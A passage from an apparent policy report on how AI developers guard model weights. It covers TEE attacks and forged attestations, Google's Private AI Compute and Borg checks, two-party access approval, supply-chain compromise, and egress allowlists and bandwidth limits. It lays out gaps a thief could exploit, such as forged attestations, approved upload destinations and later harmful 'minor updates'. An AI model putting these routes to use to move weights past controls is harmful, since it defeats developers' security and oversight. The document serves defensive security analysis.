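An attacker still needs to reach the machine. Battering RAM requires limited physical access to a server's motherboard, according to KU Leuven. For TEE.fail, the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. The security writer Bruce Schneier says in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes. A stranger on the internet could not do this, but a dishonest data centre technician or someone who tampered with a server before delivery might. The Battering RAM researchers say their interposer can turn malicious "with just a flip of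 a switch" (The Hacker News, 2025), so a server might start normally with the device already in place.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a predictable form of memory encryption. The processor turns identical data at the same address into identical ciphertext as long as it keeps the same encryption key. An observer can build a dictionary of known data and its ciphertext, then recognise parts of a secret without learning the key. Battering RAM depends on the same weakness but redirects memory addresses instead of only watching the traffic.

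Intel's earlier consumer version of SGX avoided this problem by varying the encryption at every write. But it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, according to Chuang and colleagues, while the server version supports up to a terabyte. The manufacturers gave up some protection to make TEEs large enough for ordinary server software.

### What the attacks mean for model weights

These attacks target a server's main memory, not the accelerator's memory, where the weights stay while a model runs. A design that sends the weights through a TEE on the processor is still exposed, because that TEE holds the data key and, briefly, the decrypted weights. Unmitigated Risk also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory, so cryptographic keys are not the only secrets at risk.

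Forged attestations are a greater threat to the key release protocol. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key used to authenticate an Intel processor's attestations from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could then use the key on any computer to sign any statement they liked. An attacker with that key could sign a statement containing the hash `4c91e7` and their own public key, without running the loader or using a TEE. A KMS that checked only the signature and the hash would encrypt the data key for the attacker.

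The attacker could buy a server with a suitable processor, extract its key at home and use that key to forge an attestation, without tampering with any of the developer's servers. They would still need the encrypted weights and a way to contact the KMS, which a developer would normally restrict. But the physical security of the developer's data centre would not prevent the forgery, because the compromised processor would be somewhere else.

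The researchers also undermined NVIDIA's attestation for GPUs. SecurityWeek quotes their explanation that NVIDIA's system uses a protected virtual machine on the processor as its trust anchor. Because they controlled that machine's attestation, they could present a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran a language model interface without TEE protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's checks.

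A design in which the GPU itself generates the public key should resist this trick. The KMS would encrypt its reply for the GPU that produced the attestation, so an attacker who had borrowed that attestation could not decrypt the reply. That is a good reason to prefer this design to ones that send the key through the host's processor. OpenAI proposed something close to it in 2024.

### How the manufacturers replied

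Intel said after TEE.fail that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD takes the same view, according to Chuang and colleagues, and SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue mitigations.

The manufacturers' point is fair, because they never promised complete protection against someone with physical access. But their customers often use TEEs because they do not want to trust whoever operates the machine. If a TEE works only when the operator is trustworthy, it protects against a dishonest cloud provider much less than the marketing of confidential computing suggests.

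A software update can't fix the problem on existing processors. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption through microcode, and *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on mitigating such attacks, concluded that waiting for robust hardware fixes was not realistic. Chuang and colleagues instead suggest checking where a machine is, or accepting attestations only from specific processors known to be in secure buildings. Several blockchain projects that rely on TEEs have begun to implement these checks.

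An AI developer could do the same, because it knows which servers it rents. Its KMS could keep a list of approved processors as well as approved hashes, and reject a forged attestation from any other chip. The list would not stop an attacker who had extracted the key from an approved processor, so the developer would still depend on the guards and technicians at the data centre. Anthropic may therefore rely on its compute providers for some time, although it presented this reliance as temporary.

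The attacks also show that the affected Intel and AMD processors do not meet RAND's first condition for a TEE at SL4, protection against physical attacks. Keeping the KMS inside the TEE, as RAND's condition on keys implies, could even make matters worse on these processors, because the key would sit permanently in memory that an interposer can observe. For SL5, RAND calls for a tamperproof enclosure around the whole device and frequent inspections for drill holes, replaced cables and unauthorised devices. An inspector who opened the server and checked its memory slots would have a reasonable chance of finding an interposer, which attestation would not detect.

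## What does Google say about the machines that run Gemini?

Google trains Gemini, designs the TPUs that run it and builds its own data centres, so it can guard them itself, whereas Anthropic has to rely on its computing providers to keep dishonest technicians away from its servers. Google's safety framework contains very little about the machines that run Gemini, but the company has published more elsewhere, especially about Private AI Compute, a service that uses Gemini to process sensitive data from phones. Google described it in a technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), and commissioned a review of the service from the security company NCC Group.

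Nearly all of this material is about keeping users' data private. Google doesn't mention model weights in the brief or in its general infrastructure documents, so readers have to infer how much the same measures would protect the weights.

### How Private AI Compute works

Google launched the service in November 2025 for tasks that need a larger model than a phone can run. Yagnik (2025), in *Private AI Compute*, names two early uses: Magic Cue, which offers suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and summaries in the Pixel's Recorder app. Yagnik, a Google vice president, says that nobody but the user can access the data, "not even Google".

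Three groups of servers run on ordinary processors inside AMD's SEV-SNP enclaves: a frontend that receives requests, a pipeline that assigns them to machines, and safety modules that check the answers. Gemini runs on a "hardened TPU platform", available from the sixth generation of Google's chips. Google says the platform's privacy and security are "comparable to a typical TEE", but gives few details of how the hardware achieves this.

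Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, the NCC Group review, give the fullest account of how a request travels:

1. The frontend sends its attestation to Borg Prime, the controller that manages programs across Google's network. If the attestation is valid, Borg Prime gives the frontend a signed authorisation.
2. The phone uses a certificate from its manufacturer to show that it is a genuine device, and gets an anonymous pass in return. Google signs the pass without seeing its contents, so it can't later match the pass to the phone.
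3. The phone connects through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, two internet companies. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Google and can't read the request.
4. The phone encrypts the request with a public key built into its software. The matching private key stays in Keystore, Google's internal key service.
5. Keystore uses the private key on the frontend's behalf only if the frontend has Borg Prime's authorisation.
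6. The pipeline chooses a TPU machine, Gemini produces an answer, and the safety modules check it before it returns to the phone.

The servers behind the frontend authenticate one another in a similar way. Each enclave creates a key pair when it starts, and Borg Prime signs the public key after checking the attestation. Two servers verify each other's signed keys before exchanging data over ALTS, Google's internal encryption protocol. The frontend can therefore refuse to send a prompt to a pipeline server running altered software.

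The phone checks the server indirectly. It confirms that the server can use the right key, and it relies on Borg Prime and Keystore to keep that key from any other server. This resembles the attested key release that Anthropic wants for its model weights, except that this key decrypts users' requests.

### What operators are said to be unable to do

Google says its administrators cannot access user data in the service, even in an emergency. Nobody can open a shell (a command line for running arbitrary programs) on any of the machines. The system blocks outgoing data by default, including data sent through logs and monitoring tools, and discards a user's data when the session ends.

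Anderson and colleagues checked some of these claims. They found two sets of administrative permissions, a strict one for when the service is running and a looser one for setting up and repairing servers. Google told them that a server needs a fresh installation to switch to the looser permissions, so nobody can use those permissions to read data from a running service. The reviewers thought the rules appropriate but did not examine how Google had implemented them.

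The reviewers also looked at core dumps, the copies of memory that a program can leave when it crashes. Google had turned these off, and showed the reviewers over a shared screen that crashing three programs produced none. The crash tool still displayed the programs' error messages, which might have contained user data. Google replied that its software strips variable text from these messages, though it could not rule out bugs in that process.

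### What the reviewers examined and found

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, including 15 on the public report. They studied the overall architecture, read the frontend's source code, and examined the encryption, the relay and the rules for outgoing connections. The scope excluded the phone apps and AMD's enclave platform, one of the platforms that researchers broke with physical attacks in 2025. The consultants covered the TPU platform in the architecture review but did not examine it in detail. This gap matters for the security of model weights because Gemini runs on that platform.

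The consultants reported 11 findings: three of medium risk, four of low risk and four informational. Two of the medium-risk problems could let an attacker exhaust a program's memory and interrupt the service. The third was that an insider might identify a user by matching when a phone requests its anonymous pass with when a prompt arrives. Google replied that the number of simultaneous users makes this difficult. The consultants also noted that Google and a relay company could identify users if they worked together, perhaps under a court order.

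The reviewers were not looking for weight theft, and none of their findings concerned it. They also recommended testing the running system to confirm that its controls work as designed. Their report is therefore better evidence about Google's design than about how the service would withstand an attack.

The reviewers' verdict was favourable, with one exception. They concluded that user data could reach outsiders only if Google, "as a whole organization", decided to let it. For example, Google could have Borg Prime authorise an altered frontend that sent a copy of every request elsewhere. The reviewers considered this unavoidable because whoever builds the hardware can always add a hidden way to extract data. Yagnik's "not even Google" is therefore reasonable as a description of individual employees, but it overstates the limits on the company.

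Google publishes hashes of the service's programs in a public ledger. But when the reviewers examined the checking process, only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could tell whether the service was compromised. Google says it plans to let outside experts inspect the attestations too.

### Would the same measures protect the weights?

Some of these measures could hinder someone trying to copy Gemini from a TPU machine, although Google presents them as protections for user data.

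| Measure in Private AI Compute | What Google says it protects | Likely effect on theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Relay and anonymous pass | The user's identity | None |
| Encrypted connections between attested servers | Prompts and answers | Would make it harder for a rogue server to join the system |
| No shell on any machine | User data, from administrators | Would stop an administrator from logging in to copy weights |
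| Outgoing data blocked by default | User data, from leaks and errors | Might stop an accidental leak; a malicious program could ignore some of the rules |
| Data discarded after each session | Past prompts and answers | None, because the weights must remain available |

The last two columns can differ even for a strong measure. A shell ban applies to everything on the machine, while Google based its rules for outgoing data on the sensitivity of user data. Google's team acknowledged to the reviewers that its limits on outgoing connections were an extra layer and would not stop a malicious program.

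The larger gap is that Google does not explain in the brief how it delivers the weights to the TPU, whether it encrypts them in storage, or who can read the stored file. An insider who could copy Gemini's weights from storage would not need to attack Private AI Compute to steal them.

### The servers behind ordinary Gemini requests

Google says that Private AI Compute uses the same global infrastructure that serves its most advanced models, but does not say that requests to the Gemini app or its public API go through Private AI Compute. Services that share chips and data centres can have different restrictions, so a rule against shells on Private AI Compute may not apply to the Gemini app or the API.

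Google's general documents are a better guide to ordinary traffic, although they don't mention Gemini either. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a software check that applies to every service on Borg, the system that runs Google's programs. Anderson and colleagues describe Borg Prime as the orchestrator for all tasks on Google's network. The check therefore probably applies to Gemini's ordinary servers, though perhaps with exceptions.

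Under Google's default process, an engineer who wanted to add code to a model server to copy its weights would need at least one other engineer to approve the change. An isolated build system would then produce the program and a signed record of the source code it was built from. Borg Prime would check that the program met the service's policy before starting it or issuing the credentials it needs to communicate with other services. To get the code running, the engineer would have to deceive a colleague or find a way around the process.

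Google does allow some ways around it:

- In an emergency, staff can run code that nobody has reviewed. They must give a reason, and the system alerts Google's central security team and the service's owners.
- In rare cases, a service can opt out of the check before deployment.
- Services without access to sensitive data can have weaker rules, or none.
- Some machine learning code changes too often for human review before each run, so Google uses other controls, which it doesn't describe.

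Using the emergency procedure would leave a clear record, but an alert might come too late to stop a thief who needed only a few minutes. The exception for machine learning probably matters more in research than in serving, but it could still weaken Gemini's overall protection if research machines hold copies of the weights.

Google requires the check for services that can access user data "and any other sensitive information". Gemini's weights ought to count as sensitive, but Google does not say whether they do.

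Google Cloud also publishes an overview of its infrastructure security, last updated in June 2024. Many Google machines contain Titan, a security chip that Google designed to identify genuine hardware. Machines can get credentials for the production network only if they are running the intended software and firmware. Each service has its own identity, and its owner can list the other services that may contact it. Google says it does not use internal firewalls as its main defence, whereas OpenAI emphasises network barriers. An intruder on a neighbouring machine would need a suitable identity as well as a network connection to request the weights from storage.

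According to the overview, Google keeps some sensitive services on dedicated machines, as RAND recommends for weights at SL3. The overview's examples are the orchestration service and some key management services, not model servers. Google also exempts some high-performance workloads from encryption when their traffic stays inside a data centre's physical defences. Running a large model such as Gemini across many chips is an obvious candidate, although Google doesn't identify the exempt workloads.

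### Gemini in customers' own buildings

Google also lets some customers run Gemini on their own premises, in buildings Google doesn't control. Shirodkar (2025) announced this option in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*. It uses Google Distributed Cloud, which Google manages on machines at the customer's site. The system runs Gemini on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, and customers can choose a connected version or one isolated from outside networks. According to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*, the isolated version later became generally available while the connected one was still in preview.

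In this setting, the claimed protection does cover both prompts and weights. Hecht writes in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud* that confidential computing keeps customers' prompts private and lets model owners guard against unauthorised access or tampering. Hecht works for NVIDIA, which sells the hardware. Google is less specific and says the platform supports confidential computing on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs to protect sensitive data.

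Google comes closest to mentioning Gemini's weights in Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*. It lists a tutorial on how to "Protect model weights and prompt data in use" with confidential virtual machines and Intel SGX attestation. Google does not say there whose weights these are. The listing shows that Google recognises the need to protect weights in use and has a technique for it, but not that every copy of Gemini on a customer's premises uses that technique.

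Google needs the hardware's protection more on a customer's site than in its own data centres, because the customer's technicians can open the server and attempt the physical attacks that Intel and AMD treat as out of scope. Isolation from the internet would stop a remote thief but not an employee who took a disk out of the building. Google could encrypt the disk, but a site with no outside connections can't fetch the key from a Google server each time the model starts. Google would have to keep a key service on the site or deliver the key some other way, and it doesn't explain in its announcements which it does.

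### Letting another company check

In Private AI Compute, Google both runs the servers and decides whether they are genuine. Google also sells Confidential Space, which lets customers process data that neither Google nor the person operating the program can see. Lugani and Narjala (2026) say in *Verifiable, private AI* that Intel, rather than Google, can now verify the environment before the system releases any encryption keys. Confidential Space also supports NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs.

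A customer could use Confidential Space to protect the weights of its own model as well as its data. NCC Group's *Public Report* on Confidential Space describes a spring 2025 assessment that mainly tested the system in a production environment. This testing provides more direct evidence than a design review, but Google does not say that it uses Confidential Space to serve Gemini.

Apple has demanded even more outside checking for a service on Google's machines. In June 2026 it announced that some of its Private Cloud Compute, which answers requests from Apple devices, would run on Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that hardware from at least two independent vendors must verify the software on any component that could leak user data. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the machines in the system. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla,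 2026) describes how Google's Titan chip works with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs there.

Apple's service runs Apple's own models, which Apple built with technology behind Gemini, so its safeguards aren't evidence of how Google protects ordinary Gemini traffic. They do show that Google can operate a large AI service under rules that don't rely only on Google's assurances. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

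### The effect of owning the chip, the data centre and the model

StorageReview's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Expand AI Hypercomputer Platform at Next 2026* reports that OpenAI runs ChatGPT on some machines it rents from Google. OpenAI must therefore consider what both Google's staff and its own could do to its weights. When Google serves Gemini on its own TPUs, it has no outside cloud provider to consider.

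Google's ownership of the machines also helps against attestations forged with a key from a second-hand processor. Google's checks rely on keys that the factory installs in Titan chips too, so the attacker would probably need one of Google's own machines as well as the processor key.

Google doesn't fully control its servers, even outside customers' premises. It places some in other companies' data centres, where it adds its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks. It also depends on AMD for the enclaves in Private AI Compute. These arrangements still give some outsiders access, but far fewer than renting a whole cloud would.

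The remaining threat is Google's own insiders. The reviewers warned that Google as a whole could expose users' data if it chose to. This is a serious exception to a promise of privacy, but it hardly matters for preventing theft of the weights, because Google already owns them. The more important question for the weights is whether one employee or a small group could act against the company's wishes.

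Anderson and colleagues thought Private AI Compute gave strong protection against such insiders. Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPU hardware each have separate procedures to stop one person from compromising them. If Google applied equally strict controls to every copy of Gemini's weights, the reviewers' argument would be more reassuring about the weights than about prompts. Google has not said that it does this, and controlling every copy would be harder because the weights are in many more places than any one prompt.

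Because Google owns everything, its systems can also accept a machine as genuine without a second company's agreement. Apple's rule would force an attacker to defeat hardware from two vendors. A foreign intelligence agency trying to steal Gemini might instead need to recruit several people with the right responsibilities, who could all work for Google.

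## Who can get access to the weights, and who must approve it?

If any employee can reach the weights alone, a foreign agency needs to recruit only that one person. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that employees need someone else's approval to access weights, and that this permission expires. OpenAI's account, from June 2024, covers its research clusters, while Anthropic's, from May 2025, covers the whole company.

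### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI built a service called AccessManager to control which employees can use which internal systems. Each resource has a policy that determines who can approve requests for it, and OpenAI can make the policy strict or flexible. For research storage that contains weights, a request works roughly like this:

1. A researcher logs in through Microsoft's identity service, which looks for unusual logins and can ask for further verification.
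2. She searches AccessManager for the storage she needs, and an AI model suggests roles (sets of permissions) that would let her use it.
3. She requests a role, and AccessManager sends the request to the approvers that the policy specifies.
4. If the request gets multi-party approval, she receives access.
5. Her access expires after a set period unless she renews it.

In 2024, OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest roles because people who don't know which role they need tend to ask for a broad one. A researcher who wanted a single folder might otherwise request a role that opened every folder. GPT-4 could suggest the wrong role but couldn't grant it. A person still had to request the role, and other people had to approve requests for sensitive resources.

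OpenAI doesn't say how many people "multi-party" means. If the researcher counts as one party, one colleague's approval might be enough. OpenAI also doesn't say who can edit the policies. An employee who could add themselves to the list of approvers would be nearly as dangerous as an administrator who could edit the policy of a key management service.

The rule applies to stored weights, not to the copy that a running job holds in memory. OpenAI uses role-based permissions to limit what people and programs can do on the clusters, but it doesn't say whether logging in to a node that holds weights requires a second person's approval.

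In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI still gives multi-party approval as an example of how it protects unreleased weights, along with multi-factor authentication and detailed logs. It also says it regularly reviews who can reach the weights through software interfaces. Such reviews can remove permissions people no longer need, but OpenAI doesn't say how often it does them.

OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it had reduced standing privileges on its research clusters, so some permissions there evidently did not expire. Those permissions may have belonged to programs rather than people, and they may have been unrelated to the weights.

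### Anthropic's two-party control

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. Access expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic says its security staff also have less to monitor when fewer accounts have access.

Anthropic had proposed this arrangement two years earlier, in *Frontier Model Security* (2023). It compared two-party control to a vault that opens only when two people use their keys, and pointed to similar rules in manufacturing, food safety and finance. Under the proposal, nobody would have persistent access to "production-critical environments". An employee would have to ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason.

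Anthropic said that large technology companies already used this practice widely against insiders and advanced attackers, and that even a small AI company could adopt it. It also suggested that governments require the practice of AI companies and cloud providers that wanted government contracts.

Anthropic was still implementing two-party control in July 2023 and had automated the procedure by May 2025. Its ASL-3 report lists two-party control among the enhancements made for the new standard but describes its use as "continued", so some version was probably already in place.

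The 2023 proposal covered every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model, while the control Anthropic described in 2025 covers access to the weights. An engineer who could change the hosting software but had no permission to read the weights would clearly fall under the proposal, but perhaps not under the control. Anthropic's 2025 policy also mentions insiders with "persistent access" to systems that process weights, although the proposal was meant to eliminate such access. This could just be careful drafting, but it is unclear whether anyone still has that access.

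| Step | OpenAI's AccessManager, 2024 | Anthropic's two-party control, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the approval covers | Research storage containing weights | Access to model weights |
| What the requester must do | Request a suitable role | Use a physical key and give a justification |
| Who approves | People specified by the resource's policy | A second party, not described further |
| Number of approvers | "Multi-party", with no number given | At least one |
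| When access ends | After a set period, unless renewed | Automatically, after a limited period |

The published procedures differ mainly in who approves access. OpenAI's policies can send a request to someone who knows the resource and has authority over it. Anthropic's second party could be equally well qualified, but could also be a teammate, who may understand the work better but find it awkward to refuse.

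### Shorter access or fewer people?

RAND advises developers to reduce the number of people who can access the weights. This should be possible because, according to RAND, most uses of weights do not require the freedom to read all of them. Many more people need to know a model's architecture, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers trying to make the model more efficient.

Permissions that expire reduce the number of accounts a thief could use at any given time. Suppose 200 engineers each need access for four hours a month. If their permissions never expired, a thief could use any of the 200 accounts at any time. If each permission lasted only four hours, about one engineer would have access at a typical moment. But a spy could still try to bribe any of the 200, since all of them would be entitled to request access.

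To follow RAND's advice, the developer would have to shrink the group of 200, perhaps by giving most of them an interface that runs the model without revealing its weights. RAND also recommends that several people approve access from SL3 upwards, so a developer shouldn't have to choose between the two measures. A smaller group would also make fewer requests, so approvers could examine each one more carefully.

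Anthropic includes "weight access minimization" among the measures it expects to use under ASL-3. OpenAI has a similar principle, "least privilege", under which people get only the permissions their work requires. Neither company has published figures showing how far it has restricted access.

### Changing the code instead of asking for access

An engineer might not need to request access to the weights if she can change a program that already has it. She could add a few lines to the serving software that copy the weights somewhere else when the model loads. The program would read the weights with its own permission, so nobody would be asked to approve the access. To guard against this, Google checks that a program comes from reviewed code before running it, for most of its services. OpenAI and Anthropic also describe controls on code.

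| Control | OpenAI, research infrastructure | Anthropic | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed commits | Not mentioned | Mandatory in repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure | Submitting a change in another engineer's name |
| Review | Multi-party approval before code joins the deployment branch | Additional reviews on some changes; specific teams own critical parts | Adding harmful code alone |
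| Build pipeline | Limits on who can create, use or start infrastructure pipelines | A secure pipeline that verifies signatures | Stealing the pipeline's passwords or altering a program during the build |

A commit is a recorded change to a program's source code. Signing a commit with a private key shows whose key was used, but the code may still be harmful, and malware on an engineer's laptop might be able to use her key. Review by another person is therefore the more important control against a dishonest engineer, while signatures help to identify her.

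The review rules have limits. OpenAI's rule applies to code that its infrastructure teams deploy, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it covers the experiments researchers run on the clusters. Anthropic requires additional reviews for only some changes. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files, and to help re-review minor updates to changes people have already approved. This saves time, but an attacker might try to get a harmless change approved and then add the harmful part as a minor update.

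A build pipeline turns approved source code into a program and often holds passwords for other systems. OpenAI restricts access to its infrastructure pipelines partly to protect those passwords, and it also limits access to the machines that run the builds. It stores its intended infrastructure settings as code, and the pipeline enforces them whenever the infrastructure changes, usually several times a day. If an administrator secretly loosened a permission by hand, the pipeline might therefore reverse the change within hours, although a thief could finish stealing the weights before then.

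In May 2026, attackers reached OpenAI's code through TanStack, a widely used set of open-source tools for building web applications. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*, a hacking group released 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages on 11 May. The attack compromised two OpenAI employees' devices, and the attackers stole credentials from the company's internal code repositories.

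OpenAI said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it had found no evidence that its production systems or intellectual property were compromised, or that its software was altered. The incident is therefore not known to have exposed any weights. But the attackers used a compromised software library to reach credentials in OpenAI's repositories without needing approval from anyone at the company.

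According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*, the attackers took over TanStack's own release pipeline in the middle of a build, so the malicious packages came from the genuine source. The attackers did not need to steal TanStack's publishing password to do this.

Anthropic bases its build security on the Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) framework, which includes signed records of how and where a program was built. In 2023, Anthropic called SLSA part of the "gold standard" for secure development because it would help trace a deployed model back to its developer. But the malware in the TanStack attack could produce valid SLSA Level 3 records, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages*. A record can correctly name the pipeline that built a program even if an attacker controls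 that pipeline. Developers therefore also have to protect the build machines, as OpenAI tries to do by restricting access to them.

### The cloud provider's staff

Employees of other companies can get close to the weights too, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent many of the machines they use. In its May 2024 proposals, OpenAI wrote that weights must be out of reach of "unauthorized cloud engineers or datacenter technicians" and of anyone who steals their credentials or recruits them. It also suggested two-person rules inside data centres and a ban on bringing in devices that can store data. The word "unauthorized" would allow a provider's engineer to have access with permission, but OpenAI doesn't say who would grant it.

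OpenAI for Countries is OpenAI's programme for building AI infrastructure with foreign governments. The programme's undated security policy covers access to OpenAI's information systems, intellectual property and models, and OpenAI promises that "No individual or entity will gain such access without our direct approval." A host government or local data centre company therefore could not give its own staff access without OpenAI's approval.

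Under its policy, OpenAI may approve an "entity" as well as an individual. If it approved a data centre company as a whole, that company might choose which technicians worked on the machines. OpenAI also promises continuous oversight of everyone with access, which would limit this problem if it included checking each technician. The policy doesn't explain the approval procedure.

Anthropic requires companies that host its models to have security controls equivalent to its own. These include multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, protection against insiders, audit logs and approval of access to deployed models. The controls should make it difficult for one technician to act alone. They protect less well against a hosting company that itself decides to take the weights, because its executives could direct both the person requesting access and the person approving it.

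### The dispute over Anthropic's policy

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made this objection in November 2025. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), argued as follows:

1. Anthropic promised under ASL-3 to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and it made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude is available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
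3. A team with a senior executive's support could get almost unlimited physical access to a server, for example by altering the access logs or redirecting a new copy of Claude to a different machine.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

Habryka based the fourth step partly on the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic about confidential inference. He pointed out that most of the protections it recommends were not standard in data centres. He complained that Anthropic was doing less than it had promised, but he did not call its choice reckless.

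Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for these providers. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the concern was addressed by a policy change of 14 May 2025, which excluded sophisticated insiders.

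The argument then depended on whether a cloud provider's employee can be an "insider". Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thought so and cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka thought most readers would take the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He noted that if the chief executive of a rival company counted as an insider, Anthropic could send him unencrypted weights without breaching the policy.

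Karnofsky later narrowed his claim, saying he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights. He didn't know why the policy referred instead to access to "systems that process model weights". On his reading, Anthropic still promised to stop an attacker who was a provider's technician with physical access to a server but no permission to read the weights. His impression was that Anthropic did have strong protection against such people, but he said he did not know all the details and that the judgement was not his to make.

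Habryka has the better argument about the wording, because Anthropic's list of attackers refers to "internal employees" and few readers would guess that the exclusion for insiders extends to executives at another company. It is harder to judge whether the weights were actually exposed. Habryka inferred the weakness from where Claude was sold and from what data centres normally lack, and had not examined Anthropic's arrangements. Clinton presumably knew those arrangements but gave no evidence that an outsider could check.

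Other evidence partly supports each side. The design of Amazon's Nitro servers makes theft by an ordinary Amazon administrator less likely, but the physical attacks of 2025 show how much someone with access to a motherboard can do. Anthropic relies on its providers to prevent such attacks, but a provider's guards would do little to stop a theft ordered by the provider's own executives.

Such a theft would be a serious crime and could ruin the provider's cloud business. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners. Habryka himself estimated about a 6 percent chance that, within a year, any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk. But Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attacker, regardless of how likely each member was to try.

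Anthropic has since replaced the version of the policy under dispute. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the change the most significant update to the policy so far. Karnofsky had said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. Habryka's charge therefore applies to what Anthropic promised in 2025, and extending it to the current policy would require a new argument.

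### Headcounts, exceptions and emergencies

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says how many people can get access to weights, but the dispute produced some guesses about Anthropic. Habryka thought that the broad definition of a sophisticated insider would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100 when they first read the policy. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access, and thought that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber them. The two men were partly counting different things, since many people can reach a machine without permission to read the weights on it.

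Both companies acknowledge allowing exceptions to their controls, but neither publishes how often. In 2025, Anthropic planned to make its metrics on resolving exceptions more visible, so it already had some way of tracking them. Even a rough total would help readers judge two-party control, which provides much less protection if a hundred accounts are exempt from it.

OpenAI and Anthropic also don't say whether the engineer on duty can bypass approval in an emergency on the servers that answer customers. Without an override, the engineer would have to wait if a server failed at night and no approver answered. Google has an override for running unreviewed code, and using it alerts its security team. If OpenAI or Anthropic has a similar one for these servers, one engineer could have access to the weights until somebody responded to the alert.

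## What data can leave the machines that hold weights, and how fast?

Even an engineer with access to the weights, or a hacker who has taken over a program that can read them, has to move a very large file off the network to steal them. To make this harder, OpenAI says its research clusters send traffic only to destinations on an approved list, while Anthropic says it limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights.

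### OpenAI's approved destinations

In June 2024, OpenAI said that its network blocks outgoing traffic by default and allows connections only to destinations it explicitly lists. Private links to cloud services keep that list short. If malware in a research job tried to send weights to an attacker's server, the network would block the connection, however small or slow the transfer.

A destination allowlist does much less to stop weights from being sent to a permitted address. If the list includes a file-hosting service that researchers download datasets from, a thief could open an account there and upload the weights to it.

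Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes two controls that help close such gaps. One prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. The other rejects operations on sensitive resources unless the request comes from an approved network location, so a thief couldn't use an employee's stolen credentials from a computer at home.

In Anthropic's account of serving, answers return to users through the API server, so an inference server may need to contact only that server and a few internal services, and a short allowlist could cover them. The API server would still have to reply to anyone, because a public service can't list its customers' addresses in advance. A thief might get the weights out through the API server by disguising pieces of them as answers.

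### Anthropic's limit on speed

Most of the ASL-3 controls follow practices already established at other security-conscious organisations. Anthropic singled out its egress bandwidth limits, which cap how fast data can leave, as more unusual and experimental. Because the weights are so large, a low enough limit would make stealing them slow enough for security staff to notice the unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic hopes this will eventually work even against an attacker who has compromised a large part of its systems.

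Ryan Greenblatt had made a similar proposal in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that restricting uploads and compressing a model's answers would be a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees. His proposal concerned theft over the network, and he recognised that someone might instead enter the data centre and carry the weights out on a thumb drive.

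Anthropic reports that introducing the limits improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it had to work out what data was leaving its internal systems and how. This benefit doesn't depend on how low the limit is.

A bandwidth limit can't stop a thief who is patient enough to stay below it, or one who needs only the 32-byte key.

### What each control stops

| Route out | Destination allowlist | Egress bandwidth limit |
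|---|---|---|
| Fast upload to a server the thief rents | Blocks it | Slows it |
| Slow upload to the same server | Blocks it | May allow it |
| Upload to the thief's account on an approved service | Allows it | Slows it |
| Weights disguised as answers to users | Allows it | Slows it |
| Theft of the decryption key | Blocks it unless the destination is approved | Allows it |
| A drive carried out of the building | No effect | No effect |

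If a company uses both controls, a thief must find an approved destination and keep sending data to it for a long time. The allowlist also makes the limit easier to monitor, because staff have fewer connections to watch.

If the same administrators manage the two controls, an attacker with one administrator's account could both add a destination to the list and raise the limit.

### How long a theft would take

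The figures in this example are illustrative and don't describe any company's system. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits a second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so it could send the whole model in about 13 minutes, which might be too fast for staff to respond to the first alert. With a limit of 1 megabyte a second, the same transfer would take about 11.6 days.

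The limit must still leave room for customers' answers. If a server generates 5,000 tokens a second and each token takes four bytes, it sends 20 kilobytes of text a second, or about 1.7 GB a day. Sending 1 TB would take one such server about 580 days, and a thousand of them about 14 hours.

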